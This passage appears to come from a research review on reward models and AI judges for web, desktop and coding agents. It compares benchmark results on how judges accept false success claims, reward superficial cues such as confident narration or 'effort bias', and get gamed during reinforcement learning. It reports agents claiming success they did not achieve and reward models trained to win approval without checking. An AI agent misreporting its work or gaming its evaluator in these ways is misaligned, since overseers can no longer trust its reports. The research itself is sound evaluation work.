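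On the 69 WebArena steps in the benchmark of Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o, used as an untrained judge, picked the right one of five actions 37.7% of the time without a checklist, 34.8% with a checklist it had written itself, and 53.6% with the benchmark's reference checklist. On the largest group of Mind2Web steps, the figures were 33.6%, 36.9% and 51.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the content of the reference checklist, which may reveal something about the right route. The trained 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd depended far less on the reference checklist, scoring 95.7% on WebArena with it and 94.2% with its own.

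A list of criteria may also be a poor substitute for reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a strong judge wrote rubrics for a smaller judge that gave verdicts without reasoning. Models trained with the smaller judge's rewards still learned to get high scores from it, but the strong judge scored them poorly.

Small differences between reward models call for caution, because in Web-Shepherd a change in scoring method alone raised accuracy by 16 points without any retraining. Kim and colleagues had the 3-billion-parameter model answer "Yes", "No" or "In Progress", and scored a single response in two ways. The model picked the right action in 60.7% of steps when they used the written answers, and in 77.0% when they used the probabilities of those words. Whole words allow only a few different scores, so ties are probably common.

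The choice of test steps can matter even more. Web-Shepherd scores 94–96% on WebArena but only 43.9% on the WebArena steps in WebPRMBench, although both benchmarks measure how often the model ranks the right action above four wrong ones. So even on the same set of websites, a model's score depends heavily on how the benchmark's makers chose the steps, the wrong actions and the accompanying thoughts.

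### The same recipe in chat

Chen and colleagues made similar comparisons for RM-R1, which judges chat answers. RM-R1 uses much the same training recipe as WebArbiter but different data, so their results help show which of WebArbiter's patterns are general.

On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model was right 85.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5%, and adding prompts to write rubrics and classify the question raised it to 90.8%. Distilling a teacher's reasoning into the model first brought it to 91.4%, a gain of only 0.6 points. Reinforcement learning without that step did not reduce accuracy. RewardBench is a less demanding test than WebArbiter's, where three of the four environments were new.

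The averages over three chat benchmarks are more favourable to distillation:

| Training | About 9,000 examples | Full data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| Distilled reasoning | 79.2 | – |
| Distilled reasoning, then answers only | – | 77.8 |
| Distilled reasoning, then reinforcement learning | – | 81.2 |

Here distilled reasoning accounts for 2.6 of the 4.6 points between the weakest and strongest versions, a larger share than for WebArbiter. Further answer-only training again lowers the distilled model's score, despite the additional data. The entire decline comes from one benchmark, RMB, where accuracy falls from 72.0% to 65.4%.

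RM-Bench, another of the three, includes pairs designed to expose a preference for style over substance, so it is the closest test of superficial cues in these ablations. With 9,000 examples, the model trained on distilled reasoning scores 76.3% and the one trained on answers alone scores 74.8%, a small difference in the expected direction. The full recipe scores 79.1%.

More reasoning at the time of judgment also helped in chat. Chen and colleagues trained and tested models with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and accuracy rose with the limit. But when Sun and colleagues tested judges of computer-using agents, a stronger thinking setting improved the weakest judge by a few points and the best ones by almost nothing, so written reasoning may matter less when the judge is already strong.

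### Whether the reasons improve too

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of a judge's reasons. They split human experts' explanations for preferring one chat answer to another into separate reasons, then calculated what share of these also appeared in the judge's list.

In one of their examples, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters. People, OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini all chose the answer that stayed within the limit. o3 checked the length, but o3-mini's list of reasons included the answer's heading, "Under 100 Characters", and its emoji, and matched none of the four reasons people gave. Relying on the heading is similar to accepting an agent's claim of success without checking it.

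Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained reward models by reinforcement learning with two rewards. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the share of human reasons in the model's lists fell from 25% to 21%. The share of listed reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The model had learned to earn the reward without careful checking.

The alternative was to multiply the reward for the verdict, 1 or 0, by a score for the reasons:

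reason score = (sum of the precision at each matching reason) / (number of human reasons)

Suppose people gave four reasons and the model lists three, of which the first and third match. The precision is 1/1 at the first reason and 2/3 at the third, so the score is (1 + 0.67) / 4 = 0.42. The model receives this score only if its verdict is correct, and otherwise receives nothing. With this reward, the share of human reasons rose to 37% and one-sided praise almost disappeared. During training, both versions received nearly the same reward for their verdicts, so comparing verdicts alone would not have revealed the difference. In creative writing, which the training had not covered, the improvement was only from 24% to 25%.

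WebArbiter's reinforcement stage rewards only the verdict, so its higher accuracy does not show that the reasons it gives improved. The teacher's examples and the penalty for drifting from the distilled model may prevent the decline that Wang, Liu and colleagues observed, but Zhang and colleagues do not report a comparable measurement.

### A possible cue in the thoughts

Failure in a new environment is only indirect evidence that a reward model relies on superficial cues. A model can also do badly on WorkArena because it lacks knowledge of business software.

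WebArbiter may have learned to recognise the style or hindsight of the thoughts that a language model added to the right actions in its training data. The right actions in the Mind2Web benchmark of Kim and colleagues also have thoughts that language models added later. WebPRMBench has exactly as many Mind2Web steps, so it probably reuses them. In the other three environments, the right actions come from runs by agents that normally write their own thoughts. A reward model that relied on this cue would excel on Mind2Web and gain nothing elsewhere, as the version trained by reinforcement learning alone did. A model that had learned the conventions of Mind2Web's websites would show the same pattern. The ablations cannot distinguish between these explanations because all the training pairs come from one source.

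Even with the full recipe, WebArbiter gives some weight to how an agent explains itself. Zhang and colleagues describe one failure in which an agent has to check the user's to-do list on GitLab. One candidate action clicks on the list, and the other only moves the pointer over it, which does nothing. WebArbiter selected the useless action on the grounds that it was safer and that the accompanying thought admitted uncertainty. One of the four principles it had generated for judging the actions was the clarity of the thought, with a weight of 10%.

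A direct test would swap the two candidates' thoughts, leave their actions unchanged and count how many verdicts change. A reward model that judges only the effect of an action should almost never change its verdict. None of the ablations in WebArbiter, Web-Shepherd or RM-R1 changes a cue while keeping everything else fixed.

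## What reward models read and where they disagree with people

Researchers test which parts of a trajectory a reward model uses by removing one part and measuring how the verdicts change. They also compare the verdicts with those of people who reviewed the same runs. Most of these tests use prompted judges, which are general language models instructed to judge but not trained to do so. Only a few use trained reward models, and results for one kind may not hold for the other.

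### A trained code verifier with parts of its input removed

Jain and colleagues trained their reward model for coding agents to read the problem report, the trajectory and the final patch. They trained further versions on less input and had each version choose among 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 34.4% of the 500 problems in a single attempt, and at least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64.4%.

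| Input to the reward model | Runs classified correctly | Problems solved by the chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |
| Variant that tests the role of the thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |

Only the patch determines whether the problem is fixed, but hiding the rest of the trajectory from the model lowered the score by 5.2 points, or 26 problems. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on other features, such as the agent's thoughts. But the trajectory also contains the code the agent read, the error it reproduced and the output of its tests, and a careful human reviewer would probably do worse without these too.

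The third row is more direct evidence about the thoughts. Jain and colleagues describe their variants as excluding parts of the trajectory, which suggests that this version read the actions and observations but not the thoughts. If so, hiding the thoughts lowered the score by only 1.4 points, or seven problems, and most of the trajectory's value came from the actions and observations. If the version read only the thoughts, they supplied most of that value. A difference of seven problems could also be due to chance.

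Jain and colleagues also examined the reward model's attention in one wrong decision. An agent had tried to repair a function in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and the reward model answered "YES" even though the patch was incorrect. For that answer, the researchers slid a window along the trajectory and averaged the attention weights of the tokens inside it. The two windows with the highest averages both contained the agent's own account of its work. In one, the agent said before submitting that it had reproduced the issue, implemented a fix, covered the edge cases and kept backward compatibility. The other began, "Great! The fix works." Jain and colleagues suggest that the model may treat the positive tone of such passages as a sign of correctness. A longer version of their figure also includes output from the agent's test script, which reported success on two examples.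 That output is real evidence, although the script was too narrow to expose the fault.

Attention weights do not show what caused the answer. At each layer, a language model updates its representation of a token by adding a weighted average of vectors from the tokens before it:

update = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

The attention weight αᵢ is token *i*'s share of this average, but the token's effect on the answer also depends on its vector vᵢ. Suppose the summary has a weight of 0.6 and a vector that would raise the score for "YES" by 0.1 at full weight, while a line of test output has a weight of 0.1 and a vector that would raise it by 2. The summary then contributes 0.06 and the test output 0.2, so the test output has more than three times the effect of the summary with a sixth of the attention.

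The model's representations of later tokens also carry information from earlier ones. Its representation of the words "the fix works" may include the test results above them, so a model that attends to the summary may be using the tests indirectly. To find out whether the summary itself affects the verdict, a researcher would have to replace it with a neutral one, keep everything else the same and measure how much the probability of "YES" changes.

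Thoughts can also reveal problems that the patch may not show, such as when an agent writes that it has left a case unhandled or is guessing which file to change. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, tested how much information about the outcome remains without the thoughts. They converted each action and observation into a vector with a fixed text encoder and trained simple classifiers to separate successful from failed runs of the same task. Across three benchmarks and three agent models, the best classifier reached an AUC between 0.77 and 0.95. Task difficulty cannot explain this, because the compared runs share a task.

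Gill and colleagues left the thoughts out because they found that these added no information about the outcome beyond the actions and observations. When thoughts are informative, it may be mainly because they repeat what the rest of the record shows. Even if the thoughts add no information, a reward model may still rely on them because a sentence that announces a fix is easier to interpret than several pages of test output.

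### How people labelled the runs

Four benchmarks test automatic verdicts on whole runs. OSReward (Sun and colleagues, July 2026) covers the most platforms. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains runs by web agents, and *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) covers desktop software. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which consists of pairs of runs by agents that call software tools.

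| Benchmark | Material | Source of the labels | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSReward | 1,019 runs on the web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android | Three annotators per run, and senior reviewers for disputed runs | 27 prompted judges; two trained reward models |
| AgentRewardBench | 1,302 web runs | Experts on web agents | 12 prompted judges |
| CUARewardBench | 272 desktop runs and 346 single steps | Human annotators | Six prompted judges; one trained reward model |
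| Plan-RewardBench | 1,171 pairs of tool-use runs | A panel of language models, with a human audit of 291 pairs | 12 prompted judges; nine trained reward models |

For OSReward, annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions, of which roughly 800 passed a check by other annotators. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted these in up to 100 steps. Software removed runs that failed for outside reasons, such as a website blocking the agent. Six computer-science graduate students then labelled the remaining 1,128 runs, with three students judging each run. They read every screenshot, thought and action, and wrote a reason for each verdict.

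The three annotators agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers discussed each of the other 282 and issued a joint verdict. The reviewers discarded 109 runs with quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures.

Even trained readers with the full record therefore disagree on about one run in four. When three people split, two are in the majority, so a randomly chosen annotator sided with the majority on about 0.75 + 0.25 × 2/3 = 92% of the runs. This slightly overstates how often an annotator agrees with the others, because the annotator's own vote counts towards the majority, but it gives a rough standard for judging the models.

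### Leniency towards false successes

Sun and colleagues gave the OSReward judges the agent's full text, the last five screenshots and much the same prompt that the judges labelling OS-Shepherd-100K had received. The table gives results for six of the 27 prompted judges, chosen to show the range, and the average for all 27. The hard set is 284 runs, most of which the annotators had disagreed on.

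| Prompted judge | Successes accepted, all runs | Failures caught, all runs | Successes accepted, hard set | Failures caught, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 79.8% | 86.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |
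| Average of all 27 | 93.1% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 40.9% |

Across all runs, the average judge rejected 7% of the successes and accepted 23% of the failures. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall accuracy, 89.7%, which is close to the approximate accuracy of a single human annotator.

The choice of judge matters when a developer uses one to filter training data. Claude Opus 4.8 would keep about 401 of the 440 successes and 64 of the 579 failures, so 14% of the runs it kept would be failures. Qwen3-VL-30B would keep nearly every success but also about 311 failures, which would make up 41% of the runs it kept.

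Sun and colleagues used a strong model to classify the judge's wrong verdicts and checked the results by hand. In about two thirds of these verdicts, the judge had accepted an incomplete task. For example, one agent had to run `git status`. The command never appeared in the terminal, but the judge still accepted the task because of the agent's narration.

Sun and colleagues write that this was the most common error for every judge, accounting for at least 48% of each judge's mistakes. Their figures do not support this for GPT-5.2, which wrongly rejected about 119 successes and accepted only about 45 failures. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 mini also rejected successes at a higher rate than they accepted failures. The other 23 judges did the opposite, so leniency is common among prompted judges but not universal.

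Sun and colleagues found little benefit in combining judges. A majority vote of the top three scored about one point higher than the best single judge. They also note that at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict for 99% of the runs. That figure is only weakly encouraging, because a pool of one judge that always accepts and one that always rejects would contain a right verdict for every run.

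The hard set tests how well judges handle failures that look like successes. Senior reviewers checked every candidate again and corrected 18 labels, and Sun and colleagues raised the share of failures to 70%. Claude Opus 4.8 again came first, but its accuracy was only 69.7%, no better than a judge that answers "fail" every time. The 27 judges averaged 52%.

The mix of runs accounts for part of this drop. The average judge accepted 78% of the successes and caught 41% of the failures, so with equal numbers of each it would have scored about 60%. Sun and colleagues also looked for cases that had misled people, so the hard set is a poor guide to how often judges err in ordinary use. It is better at separating judges that score similarly on ordinary runs. Gemini 3 Flash trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by less than three points on the full set but by almost 13 on the hard set.

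Windows runs were the hardest to judge and mobile runs the easiest. Judges missed perception failures, such as a misread number, more often than planning failures, which tend to be visible in the agent's text.

### When the rules are wrong

Sun and colleagues also ran their judges on three older benchmarks, where a hand-written program decides whether a run succeeded. On desktop tasks, even the best prompted judges disagreed with the program on roughly a quarter of the runs. In 88% of the disagreements on OSWorld, a judge accepted a run that the program rejected. Agreement fell from 76% to 57% on runs longer than 16 steps, perhaps because five screenshots cannot show whether every requirement of a long task was met.

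These figures may partly reflect mistakes by the program rather than further leniency. Lù and colleagues had experts label runs from five web benchmarks and compared the labels with the benchmarks' own rules. When the rules accepted a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. But the rules accepted only 55.9% of the runs the experts considered successful. In one example, a user asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent names Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the rule accepts only the park's name and rejects the answer.

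These errors can change the ranking of agents. The table shows success rates on WebArena according to the experts, the rules and GPT-4o as a prompted judge.

| Agent's language model | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but the rules and the judge both put Qwen2.5-VL ahead. The rules counted little more than half of Claude's successes. A reward model trained on the rules' labels could learn to penalise answers in full sentences, and a test set labelled with the same rules would not reveal the mistake.

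No prompted judge in AgentRewardBench reached a precision of 70%, which means that at least three in ten of the runs each judge accepted had failed. The best, GPT-4o with a text outline of the final page, reached 69.8% and recognised 83.1% of the successes. This sounds much worse than the 86% that Claude Opus 4.8 would achieve on OSReward, but precision depends on how many runs succeed:

precision = s × A / (s × A + (1 − s) × B)

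Here *s* is the share of successful runs, *A* the share of successes the judge accepts and *B* the share of failures it accepts. For Claude Opus 4.8, *A* is 0.911 and *B* is 0.111. When 43% of runs succeed, as in OSReward, the judge's precision is 86%. When 25% succeed, it falls to 73%. A judge good enough to filter a strong agent's runs may therefore be inadequate for a weak agent's.

### The agent's account and the screen

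Sun and colleagues argue that the judges are lenient because they rely on what the agent writes. They reran 12 of the prompted judges with parts of the input removed, and separately varied the screenshots.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the thoughts and the actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove the thoughts only | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Show the last three screenshots, or the first and the last two, instead of the last five | Less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
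| Keep the input and sample the judge's answer at random | Little change | 6–9% |

The changes to the screenshots had no more effect than sampling the same judge again. Sun and colleagues conclude that the verdict depends on the text and hardly on the screenshots. However, they always gave the judge between one and 16 screenshots, and even a single screenshot shows how the run ended. The others may have added little to it.

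The action text records what the agent typed and where it clicked, facts that the last few screenshots may not show. The loss of 7.2 points therefore does not measure reliance on the agent's own account either. The loss was several times larger for web runs, where typed text matters most.

Only the second row isolates the thoughts, and there the judges became slightly less accurate without them. If thoughts mainly misled judges, removing them should have helped. But the small average conceals two larger effects. A verdict has only two possible values, so every change makes a wrong verdict right or a right one wrong. If *w* is the share of verdicts that became wrong and *r* the share that became right, then

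w + r = 11.6 and w − r = 1.8, so w = 6.7 and r = 4.9

The thoughts had supported a correct verdict in about 7% of cases and an incorrect one in about 5%. Some of these changes may be noise, since removing anything from a prompt can change a close decision. Still, both readings of Jain and colleagues' results seem to apply to prompted judges, because thoughts are useful evidence in some runs and a misleading cue in others. Determining whether the harmful cases are mostly false successes would require separate results for successful and failed runs, not just overall accuracy.

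In a smaller experiment, Lù and colleagues did remove the final page. They prompted GPT-4o mini to act as a judge and gave it different views of the end of the run.

| View of the final page | Precision | Successes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and text outline | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Text outline only | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

The judge's precision without access to the final page was within four points of its best result, so this weak judge evidently made little use of the page when it had it. Stronger judges may behave differently.

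Lù and colleagues also describe cases in which GPT-4o, acting as the judge, accepted the agent's false account. One user wanted a list filtered by a particular ID. After several failed attempts, the agent wrote that it had succeeded, although the list was still unfiltered, and the judge repeated the claim in its reasoning. Another user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but described it as the right one, and the judge agreed. In other cases the judge made its own mistakes. An agent asked to buy a box of cereal put the right one in the basket and reported only that it had found it, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

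### Whether the judge checks the steps

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested prompted judges on agent runs with faults at known steps. A scripted agent handled simulated customer-support requests, always following the correct procedure. To create each faulty run, Mohammadi changed one step of a correct run and replayed the rest. The test used 300 faulty runs and 100 correct ones. In one kind of fault, the agent issues a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the final reply unchanged.

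A judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot detect those four kinds. Even so, the language model Qwen2.5-14B flagged between 34% and 76% of them in this condition. It flagged the matching correct runs equally often, so its apparent success was only a general tendency to raise alarms. Mohammadi therefore recommends a paired measure:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of the matching correct runs flagged

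For the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged, Δ was zero. When Mohammadi gave the same model the whole record and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs, so Δ was 1. When the model had the whole record but was asked only about the reply, Δ was 0.69. The wording of the question can therefore lead a judge to make less use of the evidence it has.

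The model could follow a procedure through the record, but it still rarely noticed statements in the reply that nothing in the record supported. For a fifth kind of fault, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to an otherwise correct reply. When told to check each step, the model flagged one of the promises every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. Real agents make less tidy mistakes, but the result matches the weakness that lets false successes pass.

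Some lenient verdicts have causes other than the agent's text. In *CUARewardBench*, one prompt required judges to infer the agent's actions from successive screenshots. The best prompted judge, GLM-4.5V, still accepted 16.5% of the failed runs. In one, the agent had to strike through a line of text but missed the last few characters, and the judge did not notice. In another, the user wanted larger text but the agent magnified the whole screen, and the judge did not know that Ubuntu has separate settings for the two.

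The Youtu-Agent Team sorted 53 of this judge's errors by cause. They attributed 19 to reasoning, 16 to misread screenshots, nine to misunderstood actions and eight to missing knowledge of the software. In the remaining case, the agent had compressed an image to less than 600 kilobytes, but no judge could have confirmed this from the screenshots alone because none of them showed the file size.

### Strictness and the prompt

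Sun and colleagues used one prompt for all their judges, so their results do not show how much leniency depends on the prompt's wording. In *CUARewardBench*, the Youtu-Agent Team compared two prompts. The first has the judge describe each screenshot and then decide whether the task is complete. The second also asks about redundant steps, the agent's first error and what the agent should have done instead.

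With the first prompt, GLM-4.5V accepted 92.8% of the successes and caught 70.7% of the failures. With the second, it accepted 77.0% and caught 83.5%. Its overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.0% to 80.1%. Changing the prompt can thus make a lenient judge somewhat strict without making it better at distinguishing success from failure.

The benchmark also contains 346 single steps that annotators marked as good or bad. They chose bad steps that looked reasonable and good ones that were not obvious. Given the run only up to the step being judged, GLM-4.5V correctly identified 89.0% of the good steps but only 44.5% of the bad ones. Given the complete run and a different prompt, it identified 66.1% and 67.7%. A process reward model that guides an agent during a run has the harder task, because it must judge each step without the later ones.

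*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) uses more detailed human labels for steps. For each step, a judge has to identify the subgoal it serves, then decide whether that subgoal is feasible at that point and whether the agent makes progress on it or completes it. This comes close to measuring task progress directly.

### Trained reward models on unfamiliar runs

SE-WSM-7B, the one trained reward model in *CUARewardBench*, was biased toward rejecting runs, the opposite of most prompted judges. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 860 runs of 43 tasks in the Chrome browser, with labels from GPT-4o. With the same prompt, the original model accepted 50.4% of the successes and caught 69.2% of the failures, while the trained version accepted 20.1% and caught 91.0%. Overall accuracy fell from 59.6% to 54.8%.

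The trained model recognised eight of the 16 successes on Chrome tasks, but only 20 of 123 (16%) on all other software. The Youtu-Agent Team blames the narrow training data, and this pattern is consistent with a model that learned what success looks like in one program and rejects most of what looks different. This failure to generalise is not evidence that the model relied on a particular cue, but it does show that training does not always make a judge more lenient. Sun and colleagues trained their OS-Shepherd models on many platforms, and those reward models were also much less lenient than the models they started from.

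Plan-RewardBench includes the most trained reward models, but most of its labels do not come from people. Wang, Hu and colleagues had three language models score each run, discarded cases that remained unclear and combined the rest into pairs of a better and a worse run. Two people then chose the better run in 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.71 and 0.86 for the four types of task. These figures show that people can make the comparisons consistently, but they do not measure how often people agree with the three language models.

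The pairs are useful for studying superficial cues because Wang, Hu and colleagues tried to remove the easy cues. In most groups of tasks, the better and worse runs have almost the same average length. Some of the worse runs are good runs with small changes to the agent's text but the same tool calls and outputs. To find the flaw in these, a reward model has to compare the text with the tool outputs.

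The trained models were general reward models and judges, not ones built specifically for agent runs. The table shows the best model of each kind. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Kind of model | Best example | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | Qwen-Plus | 70.0% |
| Trained, returns a number | Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 69.2% |
| Trained, writes reasoning first | RRM-32B | 66.5% |

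A version of RM-R1 that learned its reasoning from a teacher model's judgments of chat answers scored 65.0%. The trained models that write out their reasoning did not outperform the best one that returns only a number, although that model is more than twice as large.

Accuracy varied widely between types of task. When the agent should have refused a harmful request, the models that return only a number scored between 49% and 59%, while prompted judges ranged from 41% to 85%. When the agent had to recover from an error, the best model that returns only a number and the best prompted judge both scored about 75%, while the best trained model that writes reasoning scored 67%. Wang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a model that returns only a number can use explicit signs such as error messages but handles the logic of a plan poorly. Accuracy also fell as runs became longer, and several models did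 worse than chance on inputs of more than 32,000 tokens.

Their error analysis identifies two cues unrelated to confident language. When no tool was relevant to the request, judges often preferred an agent that called one anyway over an agent that answered directly. Wang, Hu and colleagues call this "effort bias". When a tool call had failed, judges tended to give credit for trying again, even if the agent repeated the same call and could only get the same error. In both cases the agent appears busy without making progress on the task. An agent could raise its score this way without writing anything false, so a warning about false claims of success would not prevent it.

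## What happens when agents are selected or trained with the reward

Using a reward model to select among an agent's actions or attempts doesn't change the agent, so a superficial cue misleads the reward model only as often as the agent already produces it. Training the agent with the reward does change it, and the agent can learn to produce the cue more often.

### Guiding an agent step by step

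Kim and colleagues tested whether Web-Shepherd could guide an agent during a run on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks from WebArena. At each step the agent, GPT-4o mini, proposed five candidate actions and the reward model picked one. The agent completed 34.55% of the tasks this way, 10.9 points (18 tasks) more than when GPT-4o mini also acted as the judge, and at a tenth of the cost. This kind of search can be expensive, and they estimated that a tree search through WebArena's 812 tasks with GPT-4o would cost about $14,000.

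Zhang and colleagues report that WebArbiter beat Web-Shepherd by up to 6.4 points on the same tasks.

Both gains are much smaller than the differences on stored steps. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, the larger Web-Shepherd ranked the right action first at every step in 85% of the WebArena runs, while GPT-4o mini did so in at most 15%. On the WebArena steps of WebPRMBench, WebArbiter scored about 25 points higher than Web-Shepherd. Every benchmark step includes a right action, but an agent's own candidates are often all good or all bad. If the five candidates differ in quality at a fifth of the steps, a reward model that is 25 points better at ranking improves the choice at only 5% of all steps.

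Small differences in per-step accuracy can add up over a run. Suppose a task takes ten steps and any wrong step ruins it. An agent that is right at 90% of steps completes 35% of such tasks. If a judge's guidance raises per-step accuracy to 92%, the agent completes 43%, but if the guidance lowers it to 88%, the agent completes only 28%. A judge whose picks are slightly worse than the agent's own first choices therefore lowers the success rate substantially.

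### Choosing among finished attempts

Shum and colleagues compared their final reward model, SWE-RM, with two older ones, from SWE-Gym and DeepSWE, by using each to choose among 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. DeepSWE's model is an improved version of the one from R2E-Gym.

| How the attempt is chosen | AUC, Flash | Tasks solved, Flash | AUC, Max | Tasks solved, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
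| Single attempt | – | 51.6% | – | 67.0% |
| SWE-Gym reward model | 0.776 | 51.2% | 0.752 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE reward model | 0.758 | 53.2% | 0.740 | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 62.0% | 0.768 | 74.6% |

Selecting among attempts with SWE-RM solved 52 more tasks than a single attempt by Flash and 38 more than a single attempt by Max. With Max, the stronger agent, selecting with either of the older reward models did slightly worse than no selection.

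This is hard to predict from the AUC, which measures how often a reward model scores a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one. For Flash, SWE-RM and the SWE-Gym model differ by only 0.007 in AUC but by almost 11 points in tasks solved. Likely reasons are that a model can raise its AUC by recognising easy tasks and that most of these runs exceed the SWE-Gym model's length limit.

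### Equal at selection, unequal in training

Shum and colleagues also used models A and B as the reward in reinforcement learning. The two models were about equally good at selection, but A had better AUC and calibration. The agent improved smoothly when trained with A, while training with B was unstable and eventually collapsed.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Reward models C and D score six attempts at one task, and the table gives the advantage each attempt would receive under GRPO.

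| Attempt | Outcome | C's score | Advantage with C | D's score | Advantage with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.9 | 1.29 | 0.9 | 1.29 |
| 2 | Success | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.3 | −0.64 |
| 3 | Success | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.2 | −0.96 |
| 4 | Failure | 0.3 | −0.64 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 5 | Failure | 0.2 | −0.96 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| 6 | Failure | 0.1 | −1.29 | 0.1 | −1.29 |

Both models rank attempt 1 highest, so they are equally good at selection, which uses only the top score. Training uses all six scores. C ranks all nine pairs of a success and a failure correctly, for an AUC of 1, while D ranks only five correctly, for an AUC of 0.56. With D, the training update makes two successful attempts less likely and two failed ones more likely.

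D is also badly calibrated. If many tasks followed the same pattern, its runs with a score of 0.8 would always fail and those with 0.3 would always succeed. The calibration error, the average gap between score and success rate, would be 0.53 for D and 0.2 for C.

Shum and colleagues argue that poor calibration itself distorts training. In their derivation, the raw score is the reward, and any gap between the score and the true success rate biases the update. However, if every score were too low by the same amount, the calibration error would be large but the average update would not change, because adding a constant to every reward has no effect on it. Subtracting the group's mean would remove the error entirely. Miscalibration does harm when the gap varies between runs, for example when the model overrates runs that end with a confident message. The collapse with B could have come from its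 poorer ranking, its poorer calibration or both.

### Adding the score to test results

For their main training experiment, Shum and colleagues combined SWE-RM's score with the result of the software tests:

- reward = score + 1, if the tests pass
- reward = score − 0.5, if the agent does not finish
- reward = score, otherwise

The score lies between 0 and 1, so a failed run can never receive more than a successful one. A persuasive closing message can only move a failed run ahead of other failed runs.

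The protection is weaker when every attempt at a problem fails. The agent made 16 attempts at each problem. If all 16 fail, a reward based only on tests is the same for each, and the agent learns nothing from them. Suppose SWE-RM gives eight of them a score of 0.05 and the other eight 0.15. The mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.05, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half the attempts had passed the tests. The whole training signal then comes from the learned score. This may help the agent learn from near misses on hard problems, but a superficial cue could also have the most influence in these cases. Shum and colleagues made such cases less common by leaving out problems that were too difficult.

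The combined reward worked best. The agent trained with it solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% for the one trained on test results alone. The agent trained only on SWE-RM's score learned faster at first but levelled off lower. The ranking was mostly the same on other benchmarks, where scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
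|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The second row is good evidence that a reward model can learn more than superficial cues. SWE-RM reads the record without running anything, yet it trained an agent about as well as the tests did. If it had mainly rewarded confident reports, the agent could have raised its reward without solving more tasks.

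The last row shows how much the results depend on the reward model. It uses a third model, trained on only 5,000 runs by an outside agent. This model's selection performance was comparable, but its AUC and calibration were worse.

### High rewards for wrong mathematics

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve competition problems with a process reward model as the only reward. They studied reward models from two developers, Skywork and Qwen. Skywork's model estimates the chance of reaching a correct solution, and its score for the last step is the reward. Qwen's model looks for the first error, and its lowest step score is the reward.

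Before any training, they had GPT-4o edit existing solutions or the accompanying questions, and measured how the rewards from the 7-billion-parameter versions changed.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the solution wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption into the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
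| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

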